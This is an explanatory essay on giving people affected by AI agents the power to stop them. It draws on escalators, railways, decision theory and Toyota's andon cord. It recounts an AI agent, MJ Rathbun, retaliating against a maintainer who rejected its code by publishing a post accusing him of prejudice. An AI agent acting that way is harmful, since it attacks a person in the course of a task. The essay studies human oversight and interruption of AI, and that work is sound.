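# Stop rights over AI systems held by the people they affect

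## What a stop right is and who can hold one

A stop right is the recognised power to suspend a running system or task without first getting the consent of whoever runs it. The red button on an escalator is an everyday example. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, advises riders in *Escalator Safety* (2026) to look for the emergency stop buttons at the top and bottom before they step on, and to press one in an emergency. Any rider may do so without training or permission.

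An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts with little human supervision, usually gives bystanders no way to stop it. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the code. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Nobody knew who ran the agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the owner kept it running for six days after the post before coming forward, still anonymously. Shambaugh had no way to shut the agent down himself, so he asked the owner to do it.

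The escalator rider and the maintainer can both be hurt by a system they do not run. People in that position may notice harm before the operator does, or care about it more, which is the case for giving them a stop right. The case against is that when so many people hold the right, some will be mistaken or spiteful, and they may halt a system that others depend on.

### Operators, affected parties and the ways a stop goes wrong

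The operator of a system is whoever runs it and decides whether it keeps running. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, uses the word more broadly, to cover manufacturers, importers and distributors as well as the firms that supply a system or put it to use. The narrower sense is the useful one for questions of stopping, because an importer has no say in whether a system it has sold keeps running.

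An affected party is a person who bears the system's effects, whether or not they work with it or use it. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces, similarly defined an "affected person" as any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system". A companion amendment, in the official record on EUR-Lex, would have brought such people within the Act's scope where the use of a system damaged their health, safety or fundamental rights. The final Article 3 mentions affected persons once, in its definition of AI literacy, but doesn't define the term. A definition this wide does little harm when it grants only a right to information or complaint, but using it for a stop right would give almost everybody the power to stop a system.

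People who hold a stop right can make two kinds of error. A false stop is a stop made when no danger justified it. A missed stop is a failure to stop when a danger did justify it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes both errors even on an escalator, where riders may pass a trapped person without pressing the stop button, or press it for no reason and injure someone with the jolt. Whether a stop was false or missed depends on the danger, regardless of anyone's state of mind. A nurse who halts an infusion pump on a reasonable but wrong suspicion has made a false stop but has done nothing blameworthy.

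A system is brittle when one mistaken, malicious or badly timed stop causes a loss out of proportion to the danger. False stops alone do not make a system brittle. When an escalator halts for no reason, its riders usually just have to walk. Much depends on the scope of the stop, which may be one decision, one type of action or the whole system. Sometimes the technology does not allow a stop of the right scope. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages until 1 July.

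A good stop also leaves the system in a safe state, meaning that the halted system does no further harm. An escalator only has to stand still. A chemical plant holds heat and pressure, and its operators have to shut it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release they want to avoid. The safe state is less clear for software agents, since tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent may go ahead after the agent has stopped. The AI Act requires that high-risk systems (its category for uses such as hiring, education and credit) be able to halt "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it never defines the phrase. There is also no practice to learn from yet, because the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*.

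### Powers that fall short of a stop

Much of what the law gives affected people is weaker than a stop right. For example, in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) the US Supreme Court recognised that employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. This protects only the person who refuses, because the employer can give the job to someone else, leaving people who live nearby no safer.

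An escalation right is the power to force a prompt review, which may or may not lead to a stop. Passengers on City of Charlotte trains have a red button that alerts the train's crew to an emergency, after which they are to stay on board and listen for instructions. California drew the line between asking and ordering after a fire in 2012 at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Under the rule, as Perez describes it, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, while the authority to order one lies with the qualified operator in charge of the unit. (A bare recommendation is weaker even than an escalation right, unless someone has a duty to answer it.)

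The same device can give someone the power to stop a machine or only the power to ask for a stop. When a passenger uses the alarm on a current British railway carriage at a platform, it applies the brakes. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. A frightened passenger may not know whether they are stopping the train or asking the driver to stop it.

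Contesting a decision comes later still. The AI Act lets people obtain an explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision about them, and complain to a regulator, which need only take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse outcome "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez considers this the right design for loans and grades, because the applicant wants the decision revisited and gains nothing from halting the model. That is persuasive where the harm can be remedied later, as when a bank grants a loan it refused a month earlier, but a complaint cannot restore a deleted archive.

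### Holders, near and far

Holders of a stop right differ mainly in how far they are from the operator. The closest is the assembly worker with an andon cord, a cord or button that the worker uses to call for help and, if nobody solves the problem in time, to stop the line. A worker with stop-work authority is a little further away. This authority is a company or legal rule that lets any worker halt a job they think is unsafe, including another crew's job. A safety representative, a worker whom colleagues or a union choose to act for them on health and safety, is more distant. The representative is still an employee but may halt work that they neither do nor stand beside.

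Passengers and patients depend on the system and have more or less chosen to use it, but they don't help run it and see little of how it works. A stranger such as Shambaugh is furthest removed from the system, having never agreed to deal with the agent beyond reading its code.

Assembly workers and workers under stop-work authority both run the process and bear its risks, so evidence about them applies only in part to outsiders, who bear the risks but don't run the process. Workers know how the machine normally runs, and their employer can train them and trace a bad stop to the person who made it. Outsiders would therefore probably make more false stops. But workers also have a reason to hold back that most outsiders lack, because the firm whose output they interrupt pays their wages. Outsiders might well miss fewer real dangers as a result. Factory results could therefore overstate or understate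 how well a stop right would work for outsiders.

The stranger has a more basic problem, which is finding out that there is an agent to stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented default of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website could use to verify the agent's traffic, and six are set up to look like an ordinary person's browser.

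### AI agents and the people around them

EU law does not define an AI agent, though the European Commission considers the AI Act's definition of an AI system broad enough to cover one. For their index, Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent if it met four conditions. It had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, using tools at least three times on its own. It had to have write access to a computer, so that it could change things outside the conversation. Finally, it had to handle loosely worded tasks of different kinds.

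An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program, which holds the passwords and carries out what the text requests. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program then sends the email. People can therefore halt an agent without the model's cooperation by revoking the password, because the program can then no longer carry out the model's requests.

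The provider is the firm that supplies an AI system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the user is the person who gives it work. If an insurer buys a claims-handling agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. The insurer is also the operator, because it decides whether the agent keeps running. The clerk who assigns files to the agent is a user, and the claimant whose file it is handling is an affected party. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the provider of the agent and the provider of the model inside it can be different legal entities with different obligations.

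Privately run agents fit this scheme badly. MJ Rathbun's owner ran it on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so that, by Shambaugh's account, no single company saw everything it was doing. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the owner, who described the project as a social experiment, may well not count as a deployer.

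### What a stop right has to settle

Perez analyses every stop mechanism along four dimensions. *Technical affordances* concern what it is possible to halt, how quickly, and with what harm on the side. *Interruption authority* concerns who may halt it. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a halt. *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. For three of the technologies in the study, the answers come out roughly like this:

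| | Escalator | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people halt? | The whole machine, at once and in general safely | One train, with effects on the trains around it | One part at a time, while other parts and past effects carry on |
| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Passengers may raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and can act themselves | Developer, deployer and infrastructure firm each control a part; nobody has authority over the whole |
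| On what evidence? | A hazard in plain sight | Signals that rule books lay down for each role | Largely the regulated firm's own judgement, which the system itself can corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any lay person's | Passengers' and professionals' | Fragments held by developer, deployer and user |

With agents, it isn't even clear what to halt. Perez lists at least six points where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the underlying processors, and the power supply. A provider can stop the model producing output, but instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another. GitHub, which hosted MJ Rathbun's code, presumably could have deleted the agent's account (Shambaugh asked it not to, to keep a public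 record). Deleting the account would have removed one outlet but left the agent running.

The stop controls that come with AI agents are for the agents' users. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four others that act autonomously. On business platforms, the only options are sometimes to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, and both are too broad for someone with a complaint about a single task.

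A person can have standing without authority. A train passenger between stations has no authority to halt the train, but has standing, because the railway treats what the passenger has noticed as a reason to act. AI rules mostly give affected people neither authority nor standing. In almost every instrument Perez surveyed, the knowledge that can trigger legal action comes from the regulated firm.

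Perez often returns to a question outside the four dimensions, which is who holds restart authority, the power to decide that a halted system may run again. Aviation has an established answer. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, allowing aircraft already in the air to make their soonest planned landing. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after a directive had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before further flight. No AI instrument in the survey assigns restart authority to anyone. A stop right does little good if the operator can restart the system immediately. But if restarting requires the consent of whoever stopped it, one malicious person can keep the system off for as long as they like.

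## Theory: what happens when many people can stop the same system

Anyone deciding whether to stop a system has to weigh the definite cost of stopping it, C, against a harm of size L that has probability p of occurring if the system keeps running. The expected harm from letting it run is pL, so stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. Forecasters have reasoned this way about precautions against bad weather since the early twentieth century, according to *Predictability and economic value*.

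Suppose stopping a system costs 10,000 in lost output and the harm it would prevent is 1,000,000. The system should then stop once the probability of harm reaches 1%. An operator who pays the whole cost of the stop but bears only a fifth of the harm compares 10,000 with 200,000, and so waits until the probability reaches 5%. Between 1% and 5%, even a well-informed operator with no malice keeps running a system that should stop. Making the operator pay for all the harm would bring the threshold back to 1%, so a stop right matters most where liability fails, for instance because nobody can find the operator.

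An affected person who stands to lose 50,000, and for whom stopping the system costs 50 in time and trouble, will stop it when the danger reaches 0.1%. That is a tenth of the right threshold, because someone else pays the 10,000. If the operator retaliates and the cost of stopping rises to 5,000, the same person will wait until the danger reaches 10%, longer than the operator would wait. The same right can therefore produce too many stops or too few, depending on what it costs to use. A cost of 500 would produce the right threshold, but nobody is likely to set it that precisely. Narrowing the scope of the stop is more practical. If the person can halt only the handling of their own case, at a total cost of 100, the right threshold is 0.2%, close to where they would act anyway.

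With thresholds this low, most stops will be false alarms even if everyone behaves sensibly. Roulston and Smith work this out for Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. A false alarm costs six villagers an hour each, or $60 at $10 an hour, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms may then be false, but the villagers stopped responding at about 67%.

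Roulston and Smith then assume that false alarms make people less likely to respond. In their simplest version, the forecaster issues a warning when the probability of the event reaches a threshold, and the share of people who respond equals that threshold. Frequent warnings therefore get little response, and the best threshold for a cheap precaution rises to about 58%. Unlike a warning, a stop works whether or not anyone believes it, so the loss of trust caused by false alarms is mainly a problem for escalation rights, which depend on a reviewer who still takes complaints seriously. It can also affect stop rights if the operator has restart authority and has got used to restarting the system without checking why it was stopped.

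### Two hundred people with a stop button

Suppose n = 200 people can each stop a system on their own. On a safe day, each has a chance a = 0.001 of stopping it by mistake. On a dangerous day, each has a chance d = 0.05 of noticing the danger and stopping the system. If they act independently, the chance of at least one false stop on a safe day is 1 − (1 − a)^n, and the chance that nobody stops the system on a dangerous day is (1 − d)^n.

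With one holder, the chance of a needless stop on a quiet day is 0.1%, and the chance that nobody stops the system when there is a danger is 95%. With 200 holders, the first rises to 18% and the second falls to 0.0035%.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how rare danger is. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a condition for any warning system to beat doing nothing. The share of real dangers it catches, divided by the share of quiet days on which it raises a false alarm, must exceed

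(r / (1 − r)) × ((1 − s) / s),

where r is C/L and s is the share of days that are dangerous. With r at 1% and one dangerous day in 1,000, the ratio has to be above 10. The 200 holders manage only 5.5. They cost about 1,820 a day on average, whereas a system that nobody could stop would cost 1,000. The best number of holders under these assumptions is about 32, at a daily cost of roughly 520. If one day in 100 were dangerous, the ratio would only have to exceed 1, and all 200 would be well worth having.

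Minimising average losses may be the wrong goal if one very large loss would be ruinous. Stephenson simulated a month of daily warnings for a hazard that occurs one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. Average losses were lowest when the system raised a false alarm on 8% of quiet days, but losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at 23%. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe should therefore accept many more false stops than someone who wants to minimise average losses.

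### Requiring more than one person

An obvious remedy for false stops is to halt the system only when at least k of the n holders ask for it. Here is what that does for the same 200 people, with one dangerous day in 1,000:

| People who must act (k) | False stop on a quiet day | Missed stop on a dangerous day | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.0035% | 1,822 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 185 |
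| 3 | 0.11% | 0.23% | 24 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.9% | 20 |
| 10 | almost never | 45% | 460 |

Even if people never made a mistake, the loss would be 10 a day, because they would still have to stop the system on the dangerous days. Requiring three people to agree to a stop removes nearly all the waste, but requiring ten leads to missed stops again.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies such rules for committees that approve projects. The best k rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. A simple majority is best when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and a project picked at random would break even. Holders of a stop right make the two kinds of error at very different rates. In the example, they overlook a danger 95% of the time and stop by mistake 0.1% of the time, which is why four people out of 200 are enough.

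The remedy fails when few people can see the danger. If only five people can notice it and three must act, they will miss it 99.9% of the time. When an agent attacks one person by name, as MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, that person may be the only affected party with any reason to act. Waiting for a second and third person also takes time, which the table does not account for.

### Waiting for someone else to act

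The calculations so far assume that each person's chance of acting stays at 5% however many others could act instead. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) gives a reason to doubt this. In his game, everyone in a group gains b if at least one of them acts, and whoever acts loses c, which is less than b. Each person would rather someone else acted, but if everyone waits, nobody gains b.

If the n people are alike and cannot agree on who will act, then in equilibrium each acts with the same probability q, at which acting and waiting have equal expected payoffs. A person who acts gets b − c, where b is the benefit to each person if anyone acts and c is the burden of acting. A person who waits gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people acts, and nothing otherwise. The expected payoffs are equal when (1 − q)^(n−1) = c/b, so the probability that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

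When c/b = 0.2, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two people, 9% with three, 17% with ten and 19.8% with 200. Each person's own chance of acting falls from 80% with two people to less than 1% with 200. Larger groups are therefore less safe, but the chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b.

The cost of acting therefore matters far more than the size of the group. For the person who could lose 50,000, a 1% chance of that loss makes b 500. If stopping the system costs 50, c/b is 0.1 and even a very large group fails to act about 10% of the time. If retaliation raises the cost to 5,000, c is larger than b and nobody acts, whether two people hold the right or 2,000.

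Laboratory experiments support only half of Diekmann's prediction. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of two to twelve. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as he predicted, but larger groups were more likely to contain at least one volunteer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested groups of up to about 100. Each member received 10 euros if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, compared with 67% of groups of three when volunteering cost 5 euros and 41% when it cost 8.

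People seem to have motives that the game leaves out. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) asked members of a group whether they would give up a little money for someone who had missed out on a bonus. Between 15% and 36% wanted to be the one who gave it, depending on the cost and on whether others would learn who had paid. The share who refused even if nobody else could help rose from about a fifth when the cost was $1 to about two fifths when it was $4.

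The purpose of the task also matters. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do another round. Between 51% and 55% offered, in teams of 3, 30 and 300 alike. Team size made a difference only when the researchers made clear that the extra work served no purpose beyond the pay.

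These results are reassuring for stop rights, but the volunteers all knew that someone had to act and what they would lose by acting. A passenger who smells something odd knows neither. They may also be afraid of looking foolish, and *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) shows how fear of public embarrassment alone can make a larger crowd less likely to intervene. None of the experiments exposed volunteers to a risk as serious as losing a job.

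A k-of-n rule makes the dilemma worse. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) analyses a version in which at least k people must volunteer, and those who do take a loss even if too few others join them. Someone who asks for a stop that never comes has annoyed the operator without stopping the system. Bergstrom and colleagues likewise conclude that their eager minority is enough unless the job takes many people.

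### One approval or one veto

Sah and Stiglitz (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways for a pair of evaluators to decide on a project. In a polyarchy, the project goes ahead if either evaluator approves it. In a hierarchy, both must approve. If each evaluator approves a given project with probability q, the polyarchy accepts it with probability q(2 − q) and the hierarchy with probability q². The polyarchy therefore accepts more projects, both good and bad. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are the same, the polyarchy does better than the hierarchy when evaluators are more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one.

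When any one person can stop a system, decisions to stop it form a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. This allows more justified stops, and more false ones, than requiring several people to agree. Decisions to keep the system running form a hierarchy, since it runs only as long as nobody objects. Sah and Stiglitz show that the two descriptions are equivalent, apart from the effort of telling everyone about a veto. That effort can be considerable for a stop right, since a stop has to reach every part of the system that might otherwise keep running.

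Their finding that people adapt to the rule is more important for stop rights. An evaluator in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck an approval, and so sets a higher bar than one in a hierarchy. By the same reasoning, people who can halt a system alone should be more careful than people whose request needs a second signature. The table above assumes that each person's behaviour stays the same as k rises, which is probably wrong. Requiring three people could make each of them quicker to press, because the others will catch a mistake, or slower, because pressing may achieve nothing, and we cannot tell from theory which effect is larger.

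### The unilateralist's curse

A system that many people can stop may be stopped wrongly even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each take a step that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the step's value with some random error. The step happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile, so a harmful step becomes more likely as the number of people grows. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and with four people the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

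Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when any one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. A right to stop an AI system gives each holder this power. If 200 people hold it, the most pessimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person's estimate of the system's value is probably too low.

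One remedy is for each holder to set a higher bar for pressing the button as the number of holders grows. In one worked case, where the values of possible steps and the errors in judging them are equally spread out, the best bar is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two people and 1 for four. In practice, a holder should ask why none of the others has pressed the button. But if the others are waiting for someone else to go first, as in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, their inaction is poor evidence that the system is safe. If they all follow this advice in that situation, nobody will stop the harm.

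A majority vote also works well in the model, though Bostrom and colleagues are unsure whether the voters should be only those able to act or everyone the decision affects. This choice is difficult for stop rights because operators and affected parties have different interests as well as different estimates. A vote corrects errors of judgement, but it doesn't protect a minority who bear the harm while the majority enjoy the service.

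Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. History suggests that many people who acted alone against the consensus did good, among them Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this concession counts against the theory. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting too much deference. The second answer fits workplaces where employees hesitate to stop a job because they fear the boss. There, a rule that lets any one of them act may bring the number of stops closer to what it should be. Where people can stop a system anonymously and without penalty, there is no such hesitation to offset.

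### Shared mistakes and deliberate ones

All the figures for 200 holders assume that the holders err independently, which they rarely will. Roulston and Smith note that whether people evacuate may depend on what their neighbours are doing, and people who watch the same machine can all be alarmed by the same puff of steam.

Suppose that on one quiet day in 100, something looks alarming to everybody, and each holder has a 10% chance of pressing stop. On other quiet days nobody presses. Each person's average error rate is still 0.001, but the chance of a false stop falls from 18% to 1%, because the mistakes happen on the same few days. Requiring three people to press no longer helps, because about 20 people press on an alarming day. The chance of a false stop stays at 1%, nine times the figure in the table. A k-of-n rule protects against one person's odd judgement but not against a misleading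 signal that everyone sees.

Shared ignorance makes the other formula even less accurate. Suppose half of all dangers are invisible to every holder, and each holder catches 10% of the rest. Each holder still catches 5% of all dangers on average, but the group now misses half of them instead of one in 28,500. Adding more holders of the same kind would not help, but adding people who see the system from a different side might, which is the best theoretical argument for including affected parties. For example, a claimant can know that the agent has the wrong medical record, which engineers watching the server would not notice, however many there were.

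The formulas also fail when there is an attacker, because malicious stops are not random. The attacker can choose the hour when a halt does the most harm, and stop the system again after every restart. If one person in 1,000 would do this, the chance that at least one holder would is 18% with 200 holders and almost 100% with 10,000. One such person is enough if any single holder can stop the whole system. Requiring several people to act together forces the attacker to recruit accomplices or impersonate other holders, which is hard among 200 employees who know each other but easy among anonymous accounts.

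### What the records should show

If the threshold model is right, people who lose little by stopping a system will stop it often, and most of their stops will be false. Researchers can test this with counts of andon pulls on assembly lines. False stops, however common, would count against the right only if records showed that they did more harm than the justified stops prevented.

Under the model, people will use a stop right much less often when doing so has worse consequences for them, even if the written rule stays the same. Workers who expect retaliation would keep working despite dangers they recognise. If they stop work as readily as protected workers do, personal consequences matter less than they do in the model.

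Diekmann's game implies that, when acting is only a small burden, crowds with access to a stop button should fail to press it several times as often as pairs. The experiments suggest that crowds should fail less often than pairs. Reports on accidents where many people stood by can show whether they failed to notice the danger or noticed it and waited. Reducing the burden of acting would have helped only if they had noticed.

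Records of public alarms can show how common malice is. If one spiteful holder in a large population is enough to cause harmful stops, people should constantly abuse buttons that anyone can press, and the abuse should grow with the number of people who pass them. Severe losses should occur mostly where one stop halts a whole system that has no safe state. If large losses regularly follow narrow stops with easy restarts, then limiting the scope of a stop protects less than the arithmetic predicts.

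## Production records: the andon cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who finds a loose part or can't finish a job in time pulls the andon cord. Toyota can tolerate thousands of pulls because most stop nothing and the rest stop only part of the line, contrary to popular accounts in which one worker can halt the whole factory.

### From the pull to the stop

Pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp on a signboard, showing everyone which station needs help. At the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, it also plays a tune, according to the plant's virtual tour, quoted in Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*. A team leader, who looks after about eight workers, hurries over to help the worker while the line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point at which every station finishes one complete job. If they solve the problem before then, one of them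 pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position.

The delay lasts between 5 and 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, in which the consultant Mark Graban draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. Toyota explained in a 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, that the delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the stations in step when the line does halt. Halting mid-job would leave workers all along the line with half-fitted parts, and some of them would probably make mistakes when they resumed.

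The andon cord starts as an escalation right and becomes a stop right if help fails, so the line stops if nobody answers a pull. A former Ford employee, commenting on Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, described a different system with a white button to call the team leader and a red one to stop the line if the leader could not help. In that system, the line keeps running after an unanswered call unless someone presses the red button. Graban suspected that needing a second button would discourage stops.

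Even at Toyota, the worker who pulls the cord does not make the final decision to stop the line. Flinchbaugh (1998) explains in *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design*, an MIT thesis based on work at Chrysler, that the team leader may tag the car for later repair and let the line run. A pull guarantees a quick response but not a stop, so it would be the wrong control for someone whose sleeve had caught in a machine. Another commenter on Graban's post, who seemed to know Toyota's plants well, mentioned a separate type of pull that stops the line immediately.

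In 2014 Toyota began replacing some overhead cords with yellow buttons at waist height, which reduced clutter and made the lines easier to rearrange. Graban visited a Japanese plant that November and saw buttons in some areas and cords in final assembly. Team leaders responded to both in the same way. The first andon, on an engine line that probably dates from the 1950s, may have had a button instead of a cord, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026).

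### How often workers pull

*The triumph of lean production* (BBC News, 2007) reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Toyota's virtual tour of Georgetown gives a much higher figure of 5,000 pulls a day, or 25,000 in a five-day week, for a plant that builds 2,000 vehicles a day.

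A Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's American operation, cited by Flinchbaugh, allows a rough check. One pull in six stops the line, and each station causes a stop about once every 550 cars, so workers at each station pull the cord about once every 92 cars. That is about every 85 minutes if the line builds a car every 55 seconds. An assembly plant typically has 250 to 500 stations, according to Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, so each car would prompt roughly three to five pulls. At 2,000 cars a day, that makes about 5,500 to 11,000 pulls, which is close to Toyota's figure and far from the BBC's.

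Perhaps the BBC's number covers only pulls that stopped the line. One sixth of 25,000 is about 4,200, which would explain most of the difference, and the BBC's reporter described a pull as "stopping the production line". The number may also come from one part of the plant or from a different year. Toyota probably has far better data, since Rockwell Automation's *Andon Solution Delivers Better Decision Making at Toyota* describes software that lets Toyota's British plant analyse its andon history.

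Whichever figure is right, Georgetown's workers used the cord at least a thousand times as often as Dearborn's. That fits the prediction that people will use a stop right often when doing so has little downside for them. The prediction that most of their stops will be false is harder to test. Five in six pulls end without a stop, but many of those are for real faults that the team leader fixes within seconds, and the published counts do not separate them from needless calls.

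### The price of a stop

NUMMI, a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota in Fremont, California, used Toyota's production system and employed mostly former GM workers. Gary Convis, its vice-president for manufacturing, told Adler that final assembly had about 100 cord pulls a day and was stopped for about 30 minutes per shift, or about 6% of an eight-hour shift (*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, 1992). If one pull in six stopped the line there too, and pulls caused all the lost time, the plant's two shifts had about 17 stops a day between them, averaging around three and a half minutes each.

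Toyota plans for losses of this size. In Flinchbaugh's example, a plant that needs a car every 60 seconds and expects to run 95% of the time sets a pace of one car every 57 seconds. If it still falls behind, it can run overtime in the gap between shifts.

Whether the lost minutes are wasted depends on what the faults would have cost had the line kept going. Li and Blumenfeld modelled this choice in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005), a paper from General Motors' research laboratory, and showed mathematically that when repairs are short, a line that stops to fix problems turns out more good products than one that keeps running. They developed the subject in a journal article, *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006).

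A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the repair time matters. Suppose a line builds a car a minute, and a share q of the cars develop a fault. If the line never stops, it produces 1 − q good cars a minute. If it stops for an average of T minutes per fault, and the stop always fixes the fault, it produces 1/(1 + qT). Stopping produces more good cars only if T is below 1/(1 − q). When one car in 20 has a fault, that limit is about 63 seconds.

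So short a limit would rule out most repairs if every fault stopped the line. But if team leaders solve five faults in six before the fixed position, each remaining stop can last six times as long. A line that never stops makes 95 good cars in 100 minutes, and the alternatives compare as follows:

| Length of each stop | Good cars in 100 minutes if every fault stops the line | Good cars in 100 minutes if one fault in six does |
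|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| 3 minutes | 87.0 | 97.6 |
| 6 minutes | 76.9 | 95.2 |
| 12 minutes | 62.5 | 90.9 |

Stops of three and a half minutes, as at NUMMI, are worthwhile on a line with team leaders but would be far too long on a line without them. This assumes that a faulty car is worthless but does no harm. If each faulty car also led to injuries and recalls costing as much as ten good cars, stops of up to 24 minutes would be worthwhile even if every fault stopped the line.

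Toyota also limits how far a stop spreads. Its lines are divided into segments, with small stocks of cars between them, so one segment can stop for a few minutes while the next keeps working. Flinchbaugh modelled a plant with 33 stations in each segment and room for 15 cars between segments. A segment stopped about once every 17 cars, yet the plant lost only about 8% of its output. With no stocks between stations, it would have lost 60%.

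When he then raised the frequency of stops from one per station every 550 cars to one every 300, output fell by 4.5%. A well-buffered line could apparently take almost twice as many stops, including needless ones, without serious trouble. This is some evidence that hundreds of people can hold a stop right without making a system brittle. But the model leaves out long breakdowns and spreads the stops at random. A worker with a grudge could keep stopping the same segment until the stocks ran out, though the team leader would know which station the stops came from.

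### Plants where the line keeps running

Ford's cords at Dearborn were much the same as Toyota's at Georgetown, and the BBC attributed the low number of pulls to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker gave Graban a fuller explanation, published in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*. Ford had spent a couple of years working with former Toyota people and had trained team leaders to answer the pulls. Its finance department then announced that it would compare the plant with a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without team leaders, and that it might abolish the role if it didn't prove its value. Liker believes the approach would have worked with more time, though he admits he cannot prove it.

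Flinchbaugh's account of how plants adopt the andon makes this kind of pressure easy to understand. Lost time rises as soon as workers get the cord, because the line now stops for faults that someone used to repair afterwards. It falls only later, once engineers and workers have removed the causes. Managers who judge the cord by its first few days will see nothing but the cost, and may drop it just before it begins to pay. (This is reasoning from a diagram, and Chrysler had no andon data for him to test it on.)

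Managers can also make the cord useless without removing it. Bob Silva, a NUMMI team leader who belonged to the union's minority faction, told Adler that group leaders were running over and pulling the cord again to restart the line, sometimes without staying to find out what was wrong. He suspected that their superiors were tracking who caused the lost time. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem had been temporary, but it arose without a rule change or punishment of workers because the people who could restart the line were also responsible for production.

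Against the Current (1989), an American socialist magazine, made a different complaint. It argued that managers under Toyota's system don't want a signboard without warning lights, because that means the line could run faster, so they speed it up until lights come on and then adjust the few jobs that can't keep pace. Adler found that a job at NUMMI filled about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with 45 at the GM plant that had occupied the same site. If the magazine is right, frequent pulls are partly a sign that workers are overloaded, and each call for help shows management how much more the line can take.

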